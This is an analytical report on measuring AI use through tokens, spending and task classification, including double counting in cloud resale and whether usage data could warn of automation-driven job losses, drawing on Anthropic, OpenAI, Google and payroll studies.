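People can also inflate token counts on purpose. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard, Claudeonomics, that ranked the company's heaviest AI users by tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend." *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that total use on the dashboard exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 workers. The total equals almost 9 percent of the traffic on Google's APIs in the first quarter of 2026, so a fashion at one company could visibly change the figures for a whole sector.

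Amazon employees had a similar leaderboard, KiroRank. Some of them ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that the tool was in beta testing and that only some employees had used it. It also said that it tracks tokens to understand costs and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity.

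Neither company has published an estimate of how much of the use was padding, and some heavy use was probably worthwhile. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Roytburg connects the gaming to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people treat it as a target.

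The companies' next steps would also have confused anyone relying on token counts. Amazon now counts AI-assisted code that reaches production, and in June Meta moved to cap internal spending on AI, Tech Wire Asia reports. Token use at such a company could rise sharply in spring and fall in summer without any change in the number of programmers it needs. Spending data would have had the same problem, since the pointless tasks cost money. Cost does limit this kind of inflation, and the size of the bills was reportedly why Amazon closed the leaderboard. But the incentive has not gone away. The Chinese company Kunlun Tech announced in February that it would evaluate engineers partly on how many tokens they used.

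### Normalized token equivalents

An October 2025 paper by SeedAI proposed a common unit, the normalized token equivalent, and a national statistic built from it, the Generative AI Intensity Index. Providers meter text in tokens but may meter images, audio and video in other ways. Under the proposal, they would convert all of these into equivalent tokens, add them up for each business customer and group the totals by industry code. Dividing each industry's total by its number of workers would make large and small sectors comparable. The paper estimates that four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) had about 86 percent of enterprise use, so the index would need the cooperation of only a few companies.

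Brookings adopted the idea as the first stage of a broader plan to include AI in national statistics. The plan would combine the index with surveys and update it as new data came in, much as the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta updates its running estimate of economic growth. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, could set the rules for counting.

The conversion rates are hard to set, and New and colleagues leave the details to a pilot project run by the providers. A minute of video could count as the number of text tokens that takes the same computation, costs the same, or is equally useful to the customer. These three methods would give very different rates, and the first two rates would change with every new chip or price list.

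The authors concede that token inflation is a problem, since a business process that once used thousands of tokens might come to use millions simply because tokens are cheaper. They suspect this was already happening in 2025, when Google's monthly total more than doubled to almost a quadrillion. They also expect that future models may split text differently depending on its content, which would make the unit less stable. They want the index to correct for these problems but leave government and industry to work out together how to do it.

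All of the claims office's tokens are text, so converting them to equivalents changes nothing and the index still rises tenfold. To remove the inflation, a statistician would have to know that the office used ten times as many tokens per claim, which requires a count of claims that the provider may not have. Normalized tokens could make OpenAI's figures comparable with Google's in the same month, but they would help much less in comparing this year with last year, and a warning depends on that comparison.

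### A quality-adjusted index

Korinek (University of Virginia and Anthropic's research institute) and McKelvey (Bank of Canada) start from computation and spending instead. They estimate total US AI output, adjusted for quality, in five steps.

1. From projections of data centers' electricity use and the power that each type of AI chip draws, they estimate how many hours the chips ran.
2. They multiply these hours by the rental price of each chip. This gives total spending on AI computation of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
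3. They assign half of the computation to inference and half to research and training.
4. They build a price index for inference from OpenRouter's records of the cheapest model at each level of performance. The price per token falls by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys roughly 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. Because responses also become 2.2 times as long each year, they divide 35 by 2.2 and conclude that a dollar buys about 16 times as much output.
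5. They multiply the growth in spending by this gain. For inference, that is about 2.45 × 16, or 39-fold growth a year. For training they use a slower gain, based on estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year, and get roughly ninefold growth.

Weighting the two halves by their share of spending gives growth of about 24-fold in both 2024 and 2025, while spending grew just over 2.4-fold in each year. The fourth step explicitly corrects for token inflation, but only for longer responses. It omits agents' rereading, which would lower the estimate, and the caching discount, which would raise it. The method also assumes that providers' profit margins stayed about the same, since otherwise a fall in price might not reflect a fall in cost.

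The economics blog Conversable Economist objects that such adjustments measure improvements in what producers supply and do not directly measure how much buyers value them. More speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. Statisticians face the same problem with computers, but the adjustment for AI is so large that it determines nearly the whole result. For the claims office, a year's adjustment would turn constant spending of $1,000 into a 16-fold increase in output. The office still handles 10,000 claims, so this figure is even less accurate than the tenfold rise in tokens.

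Korinek and McKelvey accept that the connection between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use a more powerful model than a task needs. Their main argument is that the index would record AI's growing capacity before it shows up in economic output, which they expect to happen, perhaps abruptly, if AI becomes a close substitute for human labor. They also expect AI prices to fall more slowly in that case. That seems a good reason to publish the index as a measure of what the AI industry could do. It is much less useful for identifying which jobs are at risk, partly because it covers the whole country. Applying the same price index to every sector would multiply each sector's spending by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged.

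### Attempts to count finished work

Some companies have tried to count results directly. Salesforce, which sells business software, introduced "agentic work units" in 2026 and said its platform had already produced 2.4 billion of them. The formula for these units gives a result specific to each customer. Axios' *AI+* (2026) points out that Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks. A regulator could not compare these units with another seller's, and Salesforce has an interest in seeing the count grow.

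*Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, by Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the Emirati AI company G42, adjusts token counts to make them harder to game. Its formula gives a prompt less weight the more it resembles recent ones, then multiplies the result by factors for the task's complexity, the AI's autonomy and the user's seniority. So far it has been illustrated only with made-up data. The discount for repetition would catch an employee who ran the same prompt all night to climb a leaderboard, but it would also apply to an insurer's prompts for processing thousands of nearly identical claims, and one would expect such repetitive work to be automated early.

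### Which unit to use

Tokens are the best unit for tracking one kind of work over a few months, if the figures identify the model and separate new input, cached input and output. An analyst could then ignore a jump that coincided with a change of model.

Spending is the better unit for comparing sectors, or for judging how much AI matters to a business. A price cut that reaches every customer lowers spending in every sector, so it has little effect on the comparison. The comparison is less reliable when sectors use AI in different ways. For example, programmers use agents more than most workers do, so better caching has probably reduced spending on software development more than on customer service.

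Computation is most useful for questions about physical limits, such as how many copies of a compute-intensive new system could run at once. It also suits measuring AI companies' internal use, because no customer pays for that use.

Providers could report tokens and spending together, since both are in the same billing records, but those figures alone would not show whether a customer was doing more jobs or using more tokens on each one. The claims office used ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price. An office that kept using 20,000 tokens per claim, got the same price cut and took on ten times as many claims would have identical figures. A count of separate jobs would distinguish them, because the first office handled 10,000 claims and the other handled 100,000. Providers could approximate this count by grouping all the requests an agent makes for one job and counting the groups.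 This would be easy to add to any reporting scheme and would remove much of the token inflation.

Even a count of jobs would not show that the insurer had decided to let the model close 80 percent of claims alone, because the insurer's claims system records who closed each claim and the provider's bill does not. If providers report jobs as well as tokens, the first premise is therefore reasonable when applied to how much work involves AI. It is weak for judging how much of that work people have stopped doing.

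## Assigning AI use to sectors and tasks

Billing records don't show what the tokens were used for. To count use by sector, a provider can look up each paying customer's industry. To count it by task, the provider can have a model read a sample of conversations and label the work in them.

### Matching customers to industry codes

American statisticians sort workplaces by main activity, using North American Industry Classification System codes. The code for law offices is 541110. To assign a law firm's tokens to a sector, a provider would take the firm's name, address and tax number from its account, look the firm up in a business register such as the Census Bureau's, and copy the code. It would do the same for its other customers and add up the tokens under each code. SeedAI's proposed index would work this way.

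This method takes little work and doesn't require anyone to read prompts. Its usefulness depends partly on how many digits of each industry code the index publishes. The two-digit code 54 covers professional, scientific and technical services, a sector that includes law firms, accountants and companies that write custom software. Programming makes up so much of AI use that the figure for sector 54 could double without any change in how much law firms use AI. Four digits are enough to separate legal services (5411) from computer systems design (5415).

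Large companies are harder to place, because a sector code applies to a single workplace while an AI bill may cover a whole company. Suppose a retailer has 90,000 shop workers and a banking arm with 10,000, and uses 10 billion tokens a month. Dividing by headcount assigns 1 billion tokens to banking, even if the bank's staff used nearly all 10 billion. Separate accounts for each division would solve this, but the provider can't force a customer to set them up. Very small customers, such as a self-employed bookkeeper who pays by credit card and uses a personal email address, may not match anything in the register.

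### Having a model label the work

Anthropic has published measurements of AI use by task since early 2025, in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), used the following method.

1. They took one million conversations from Free and Pro accounts in December 2024 and January 2025, leaving out all business customers.
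2. Claude compared each conversation with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. O*NET has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many to choose from at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. Claude picked a broad branch, then a narrower one, until it reached a single task.
3. To protect privacy, they dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts.
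4. They added the tasks up into occupations, and the occupations into broad groups.

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations with Claude, and arts and media occupations for 10.3 percent. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 4 percent. Handa and colleagues labeled 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation.

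Later editions added business traffic through the API, but each sampled only about a week of use. The newest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, samples conversations every day. It separates API traffic from chats and from Cowork, an agent for office work. It also labels what each conversation produced. An explanation was the output in 17 percent of chats and Cowork sessions, a document or report in 15 percent, and guidance in 11 percent. Computer and mathematical tasks now make up roughly 30 percent of use.

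Daily sampling also allows a rough check on the method. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on April 15 and fell sharply the next day, so the classifier evidently picked up a real change in tax-related use. However, an agency watching accountancy would have raised a false alarm if it had not known about the deadline.

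OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers a much broader range of users. It classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, both by topic and by O*NET's general work activities, which are broader than its tasks. By the end of the period, about 73 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Computer programming accounted for 4.2 percent of all messages.

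The largest sample, 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, comes from *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). It covers the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and unpaid use of the Gemini API. Software first separated work from non-work conversations and grouped similar ones, and a model then matched each group of work conversations to O*NET. Non-work conversations went into the categories of a government survey of how Americans spend their time. Work made up 14 percent of use in the app and AI Mode. Work use appeared in 68 percent of occupations, which employ 88 percent of American workers, but in the median occupation with any use, people used Gemini for only 21 percent of the tasks.

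| Study | Sample | What it counts | Work categories | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | One million Claude conversations, winter 2024–25 | Conversations | O*NET tasks and occupations | All business customers |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Daily samples, spring 2026 | Conversations, with tokens per conversation | O*NET tasks and occupations, plus type of output | Claude use through cloud companies |
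| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, 2024–25 | Messages | Topics and O*NET work activities | Business plans and the API |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million Gemini interactions, April 2026 | Interactions | O*NET tasks and occupations | Paid API use and most other Google products |

### What the task counts can be compared on

None of these studies measures spending, and only Anthropic's June edition reports tokens by type of work. The choice of unit changes the results a lot. In the June edition, a typical conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. A token count therefore gives one app about as much weight as fifteen explanations, whereas a conversation count weights them equally. Conversations about the tasks of high-wage occupations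 also use roughly twice as many tokens as those about low-wage ones, so a token count would draw attention to well-paid work. An agency worried about clerical jobs would probably want to count conversations, because that gives more weight to short, routine requests.

Different units alone can't explain the gap between 37.2 percent for computer tasks on Claude and 4.2 percent for programming on ChatGPT. The categories also differ, and Claude attracts more programmers. Pooled figures from the two companies would show a shift toward programming whenever Claude gained customers from ChatGPT, even if each person kept doing the same work.

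The results also depend on the minimum number of users and the sample size. Google counted a task only if at least 25 people had used Gemini for it, while Anthropic required five accounts. Google's stricter test lowers its figures, which show AI use in at least a quarter of tasks for around 30 percent of occupations, compared with Anthropic's 36 percent. A larger sample raises the figures. A task that appears in one of every 200,000 conversations would turn up about five times in a sample of one million, too few for Anthropic to count, but about 75 times in a sample of 15 million. The share of tasks that AI has reached can therefore rise simply because a company analyzes more conversations.

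Chance most affects the measured shares of rare tasks, which are the majority. In *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 tasks on Claude, with the ten most common making up 24 percent of conversations in the chat app. The others average about 0.025 percent each, or 250 conversations in a sample of a million. The standard error of a count of 250 is about 16, so a change of less than about 18 percent between two such samples could easily be chance. A company could reduce this error by sampling more conversations, but this would take more computation.

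Classifying more conversations would not remove classification errors. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations are legal work. The model correctly labels 90 percent of them but also labels 0.5 percent of the other 990,000 as legal. It therefore counts 13,950 legal conversations, more than a third of them wrongly. If real legal use then doubles to 20,000, the count rises to 22,900, an increase of only 64 percent. These false positives hide part of the growth, and the effect is largest in small fields. Google's team found that their classifiers did at least as well as human experts, but they warn that results are less certain for narrow occupations than for broad groups.

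A task label also doesn't identify the person's job. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions. Presumably the managers were writing, programming and analyzing data. A question about contract law could come from a lawyer, or from a tenant who would otherwise have paid one. Either use could reduce demand for lawyers, but only the lawyer's would appear in an industry count.

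### One contract, three records

Suppose a law firm stops pasting contracts into a chatbot and buys a contract-review tool instead. The software company that sells the tool uses a model through a cloud service, which runs the model under license from its developer. If the firm's contracts use 100 million tokens in one month, each company in the chain has a record of those tokens.

| Company reporting | Its customer | Industry of that customer | Tokens |
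|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Cloud company | Computing infrastructure (5182) | 100 million |
| Cloud company | Software company | Software publishing (5132) | 100 million |
| Software company | Law firm | Legal services (5411) | 100 million |

If all three report, the national total includes 300 million tokens, and only a third of them are assigned to law. A scheme that covers only developers and cloud companies would count 200 million and assign none to law. Economists face a similar problem when they measure a country's output, because adding the miller's sales to the baker's would count the flour twice.

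One rule would fix both errors: the company that runs the model counts the tokens, and the company that sells to the final user supplies the industry code. The software company would attach 5411 to every request from the law firm. The cloud company, which runs the model, would report 100 million tokens under that code, and the developer would not report them. Requests without a code would go into an "unassigned" category, because filing them under software would bring the error back. The software company would also need a separate account for its own programmers, whose use does belong under software.

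Software companies may not want to reveal their customers to a cloud company that might also be a competitor. They could instead report each quarter the percentage of their use that comes from each sector, for example 60 percent legal and 40 percent insurance, and the cloud company would divide their total accordingly. The percentages would have to be based on tokens, because a customer that pays 10 percent of the subscription fees may use half of the tokens.

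Resale through cloud companies is probably large enough for the rule to matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Microsoft used computing power equal to perhaps 25 percent of OpenAI's total, and at most 50 percent, to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI divided its own computing about evenly between inference and research that year. On these estimates, Microsoft used about 25 units of computing to run OpenAI's models for every 50 that OpenAI used for inference, so about a third of the inference on those models took place outside OpenAI's own data centers.

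The law firm's case should be easier for task classification, since a contract looks the same whoever pays. In practice, none of the three companies' studies would include these tokens. Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, Google's researchers did not have the content of paid API requests, and OpenAI's study covers consumers. The studies are therefore weakest on AI that businesses have built into their own systems, which is also where one would expect agents to take over whole processes.

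### OpenRouter's records

OpenRouter is the best public source on API traffic across companies. For each request it records the time, the model, the provider, the input and output tokens, and whether the model called other software. It takes the user's country from the billing address. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these records for more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text.

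OpenRouter runs about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses through a Google text classifier to find out what people use the models for. The sample comes from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier uses at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt to assign topics such as programming, translation or roleplay. This is enough to classify a question someone has typed, but agents' requests often begin with pages of standing instructions, so the label may describe the agent rather than its task.

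OpenRouter's share of world use is small. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reported that it handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone. By June 2026 OpenRouter was handling around 250 trillion a month, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide, which would put OpenRouter's share at just under 2 percent.

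A random 2 percent sample would be plenty, but OpenRouter's users are not typical. They are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and many choose on price. Open-weight models had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and Sacra puts Chinese models alone at more than half by June 2026. Over half of the open-weight use that Aubakirova and colleagues measured was roleplay and storytelling, and more than half of all use came from outside the United States. Large companies that have direct contracts with model providers are mostly absent, so a large law firm's move to AI agents might never appear in the data. A jump in OpenRouter's legal category could come from one startup with a popular app.

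### Use outside the records

#### Open-weight models on a firm's own machines

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples. The chairs began their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

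The report is good evidence that well-known companies use these models, but a list of adopters doesn't show how many tokens they use. Some of this use is metered, because many customers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, and the host counts tokens just as OpenAI does. Tokens are missing from providers' records only when a firm runs the model itself, on machines it owns or rents.

When a firm moves requests from an AI provider to a model it runs itself, its AI use can appear to fall. If a bank moved 40 percent of its requests from Claude to a model in its own data center, an index based on providers' records would show a 40 percent drop in the bank's use. Banks, hospitals and defense companies have the strongest reasons to keep data in-house, so the error would be larger in those sectors.

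#### Personal accounts at work

A lawyer who pastes a clause into the free Gemini app uses AI for work, but the industry count misses this use because the firm has no account. Such use seems to be very common. Google estimates that the 14 percent of conversations about work represents between 135 and 260 million people a month. Some of them are self-employed, and others may only have asked about a subject that resembles work. OpenAI's study, which excludes company accounts, still classified about a quarter of messages as work.

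Task classification does include these conversations, which is a good reason to use both methods. A provider could also ask free-account users which industry they work in. Many would skip the question, but even a modest response rate would show whether lawyers use personal accounts more than nurses do.

#### AI inside other software

People often use AI without opening an AI product. Google's study leaves out its office software, Workspace, which has more than 3 billion users. It also leaves out the AI summaries in Google's search results, which reach over 2.5 billion. Google's own products account for most of the tokens it processes, and Google could classify that use by task. Industry codes would be less useful, since most people who see a search summary are not paying customers.

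Software can also hide which model is running. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Slashdot. If a programmer using Claude inside Cursor switches to Composer 2 and uses AI as much as before, Anthropic's count still falls. An index built only from the largest model developers' records would then show a decline in AI use among programmers. Including Cursor and other large software companies would correct this, as long as they reported only the models they ran themselves.

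#### Use abroad

A country that wants early warning of AI's effects on its own workers has to separate their AI use from use in other countries. Billing addresses are only a rough guide, because a multinational may pay for all its offices through one account. Use by a US law firm's London office could then be counted as American. Americans also buy directly from foreign providers, which a US reporting rule might not cover.

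Language and local law add further gaps. Only about a third of Gemini conversations are in English, and Google could not classify European API traffic. O*NET describes American jobs, so a task that is common in Indonesia or Nigeria may have no good match. That limitation is acceptable for a US agency, but it makes the published task shares, many of which are global, a poor guide to any other country's economy.

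### Limits from chips, clouds and electricity

Every token takes a chip and electricity to produce, even if no provider counts it. In principle, an analyst could estimate all the AI computing in the world, subtract what known providers use, and treat the rest as an upper limit on unmetered use.

OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rented had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided this by the power that each type of chip and its server draw, and estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. By then the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Those three companies and the AI labs at Google and Meta together had less than half of the world total.

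More than half of the world's AI computing therefore took place outside the five best-equipped developers. Only some of it can have been unmetered use of language models. The rest includes smaller developers, hosting companies that keep records, video generation, biology, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The total is an upper limit on unmetered use, but a loose one, at several million chips.

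Converting chips into tokens makes the estimate even less precise. Epoch AI modeled how fast Nvidia's newest chips, which have about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6. Its estimates ranged from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, because chips run much slower when each request contains a long text. Known world use is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, counting both input and output. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, as in Epoch AI's short requests, roughly 560 million of those are output, or 3 percent of the 20 billion the chips could produce on such requests. That limit is more than thirty times known output, so it doesn't establish whether hidden use is negligible or very large.

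Physical data are even less likely to reveal what a single firm does. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 of these chips can produce around 400,000 output tokens a second on short requests, or about 9 trillion tokens a month including input. At that rate, seven racks running constantly could have handled the 60 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in 30 days. With longer requests and normal idle time, the same work would have taken perhaps twenty racks. Twenty racks draw roughly 2.5 megawatts, about a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity. An ordinary bank or law firm would need far less, and nobody could identify its power use in regional electricity data.

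Cloud companies' rental records are more promising because they identify the customer. If a hospital group rents 500 AI chips, the cloud company can look up its industry code and calculate the most inference those chips could perform. But the company usually can't tell whether the hospital group is running a language model, training one or analyzing scans. Firms that own their chips would not appear in these records.

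Firms know what they run, so the Census Bureau could add a question to its survey asking whether a business runs AI models on machines it owns or rents, and on roughly how many chips. The answers would be imperfect because few businesses respond, but each would already have an industry code. This would probably help the second premise more than a better estimate of the world's chips, which can't be used to assign tokens to sectors.

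## AI use as a warning of rapid automation

If providers counted separate tasks as well as tokens, and software companies passed on their customers' industry codes, a labor ministry could watch AI use grow in insurance claims or legal research. The third premise is that the ministry would see this growth before employment changed and before surveys or benchmarks showed it. Whether this premise holds depends on what firms do between first trying AI and needing fewer people.

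### From a first trial to fewer jobs

An insurer might automate its claims work in five steps. A few employees try a model on old claims. The office uses it on every new claim, and an employee checks each draft. After some months of good results, the insurer lets the model close many claims without a check. Managers find that staff have time to spare, so the insurer stops advertising vacancies. The number of employees then falls as people leave or the insurer lays some off.

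| Step | Change in the provider's records | Where else it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | A small, irregular number of tokens | Adoption surveys |
| Routine use | A steep rise in tokens | Surveys of how often staff use AI |
| Delegation without review | Possibly none | The insurer's own claims system |
| Changed hiring | None | Job advertisements, payroll records |
| Changed employment | None | Payroll records, unemployment figures |

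The provider's records change most at the second step, when use becomes routine. Their lead time over hiring data is the interval between that step and the first vacancy the insurer doesn't fill. This could be a few months at one firm and several years at another.

The delay between a change in hiring and a change in employment is easier to estimate because it depends on staff turnover. If 15 percent of the claims staff leave each year and the insurer replaces none of them, the claims staff will shrink by 28 percent in two years without layoffs. If the insurer replaces half, it will shrink by 14 percent. The number of employees aged 22 to 25 should be one of the first employment figures to change. About a quarter of them turn 26 each year, so their number falls quickly when firms stop hiring.

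Firms that use AI heavily seem to cut hiring before they cut staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two thirds of them were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated, according to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026). One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so these proportions are a poor guide to the whole economy. But an Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo also found that the adjustment was mainly in hiring and entry into jobs.

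### The split between automation and augmentation

Growth in use would be a better warning if the records also showed whether people were handing work over to AI or getting help with it. Anthropic publishes this breakdown for a sample of Claude conversations. Claude assigns each conversation to one of five types, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop," the user asks for something, such as an edited email, and then sends the result back with a short correction. The other three types count as augmentation: working through a task together, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to comment on the user's own work.

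The line between a feedback loop and working through a task together is thin, and the split has swung a lot. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for its chat app:

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

An agency that announced a shift toward automation based on the August figures would have had to retract much of that claim three months later. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, may have led people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still believes the underlying trend is toward automation and that the August figure overstated its speed.

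The split can also change when people move their work to another product. The Decoder reports that by February 2026 programming was shifting from the chat app to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a growing share of use. If 450 of 1,000 chats are automation and programmers move 100 of those to Claude Code, automation's share of chats falls from 45 to 39 percent, even though people delegate as much as before.

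People also delegate more in some products than in others. In Anthropic's June edition, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. The number of human prompts per finished piece of work may be a more direct sign of delegation than the five types, and a provider could count the prompts without reading the text.

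The API figures look much more alarming than those for chat. In Anthropic's September 2025 edition, 77 percent of business use was automation and 12 percent was augmentation. Landymore's *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI’s Effects on Job Market* and Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) both presented the 77 percent as a share of companies. It is a share of use, so a few firms that send many requests could account for most of it. API requests usually come from software, which doesn't go back and forth with the model as a person does in chat. A contract-review tool sends one request and gets one answer, and Claude would probably label this as automation even if a lawyer then read every line.

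### Why a delegated task is not a lost job

A job consists of many tasks, and someone who delegates one of them to AI usually spends the time saved on the others. The delegated task may also be one that nobody did before. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*, an analysis of AI's effect on economic statistics, gives the example of a literature review whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2, so people start running one before every project. The additional reviews don't take work from reviewers, because nobody would have paid for them at the old price.

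Heavy token use can even be a sign that people are closely involved. Conversations about the tasks of high-wage occupations use more tokens than those about low-wage ones, and Anthropic found that users also take about 1.5 times as many turns in them. But users tend to leave the most decisions to Claude when producing the types of output that use the most tokens, such as apps. An analyst would need to know the kind of work to judge whether a rise in tokens reflects more automation or more human involvement.

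Among the roughly 9,700 users in Anthropic's survey, those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and their chances of finding a new job. Enthusiasm for AI may explain part of this, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had been using Claude. A more basic limitation is that the survey covers only current users, so it would mostly miss people who were never hired for junior jobs.

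### Does heavier use come before lower employment?

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use ADP for payroll. It divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how much language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

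Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 percent gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no economy-wide displacement. The gap came from hiring. Departures and layoffs can't explain it, because their rate among young workers dropped in highly exposed occupations too, and by no less than in the least exposed ones.

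This ranking is about what AI could do, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people do with it. In a single model, they compared the change in each occupation's employment with three measures of its Claude use: the automation share, the augmentation share, and the overall amount. A one-standard-deviation increase in the automation measure was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percent for 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4 percent for 26- to 30-year-olds. After controlling for the two shares, the amount of use had no statistically significant association with young workers' employment. A count of tokens by occupation might therefore be a poor warning unless it distinguished automation from augmentation.

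The result for the youngest workers was similar (about 8 percent) with data from three later editions of Anthropic's index. The ranking of occupations by automation seems steadier than the overall split, so it may be more useful for identifying which occupations to watch than for predicting when automation will speed up.

None of this shows that usage data can predict employment. The employment changes cover 43 months, and the main usage data came out in March 2025, 28 months into that period. Firms that had already cut junior hiring for other reasons might have turned to AI because they were short of junior staff, which would produce the same correlation.

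No published study appears to have forecast employment from AI usage data alone and then checked the forecast against later employment figures. Brookings describes several prominent studies as combining measures of AI exposure or use with recent employment data, which tests for correlation. The closest attempt comes from Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, who built a measure called observed exposure, the share of an occupation's work that Claude already does. It gives automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, and it weights tasks by the time workers spend on them. Computer programmers score 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers score zero.

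Massenkoff and McCrory compared this measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The measure therefore agrees with the forecast, but the forecast could be wrong. They note that the government's past occupational projections have added little predictive value beyond a simple extension of existing trends. In actual outcomes, they found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. Young workers started jobs in those occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this drop was barely statistically significant.

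A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could rank occupations by their Claude use in early 2025, then see whether the ranking predicts changes in ADP's employment figures from April 2025 to June 2026. To be useful, the ranking would have to predict these changes better than past employment trends and the older exposure ratings do, and sooner than the payroll data shows them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) announced a public dashboard that will update its main results every month.

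### Other explanations, and evidence from France and Canada

The young workers' gap may have causes besides AI. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, responding to an earlier version of the payroll study, attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. With that control, the estimated gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was still 18 percentage points, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

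Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about 9 points. This control could be removing a real effect of AI, which may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. But it could also be correcting for something else that has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

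The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

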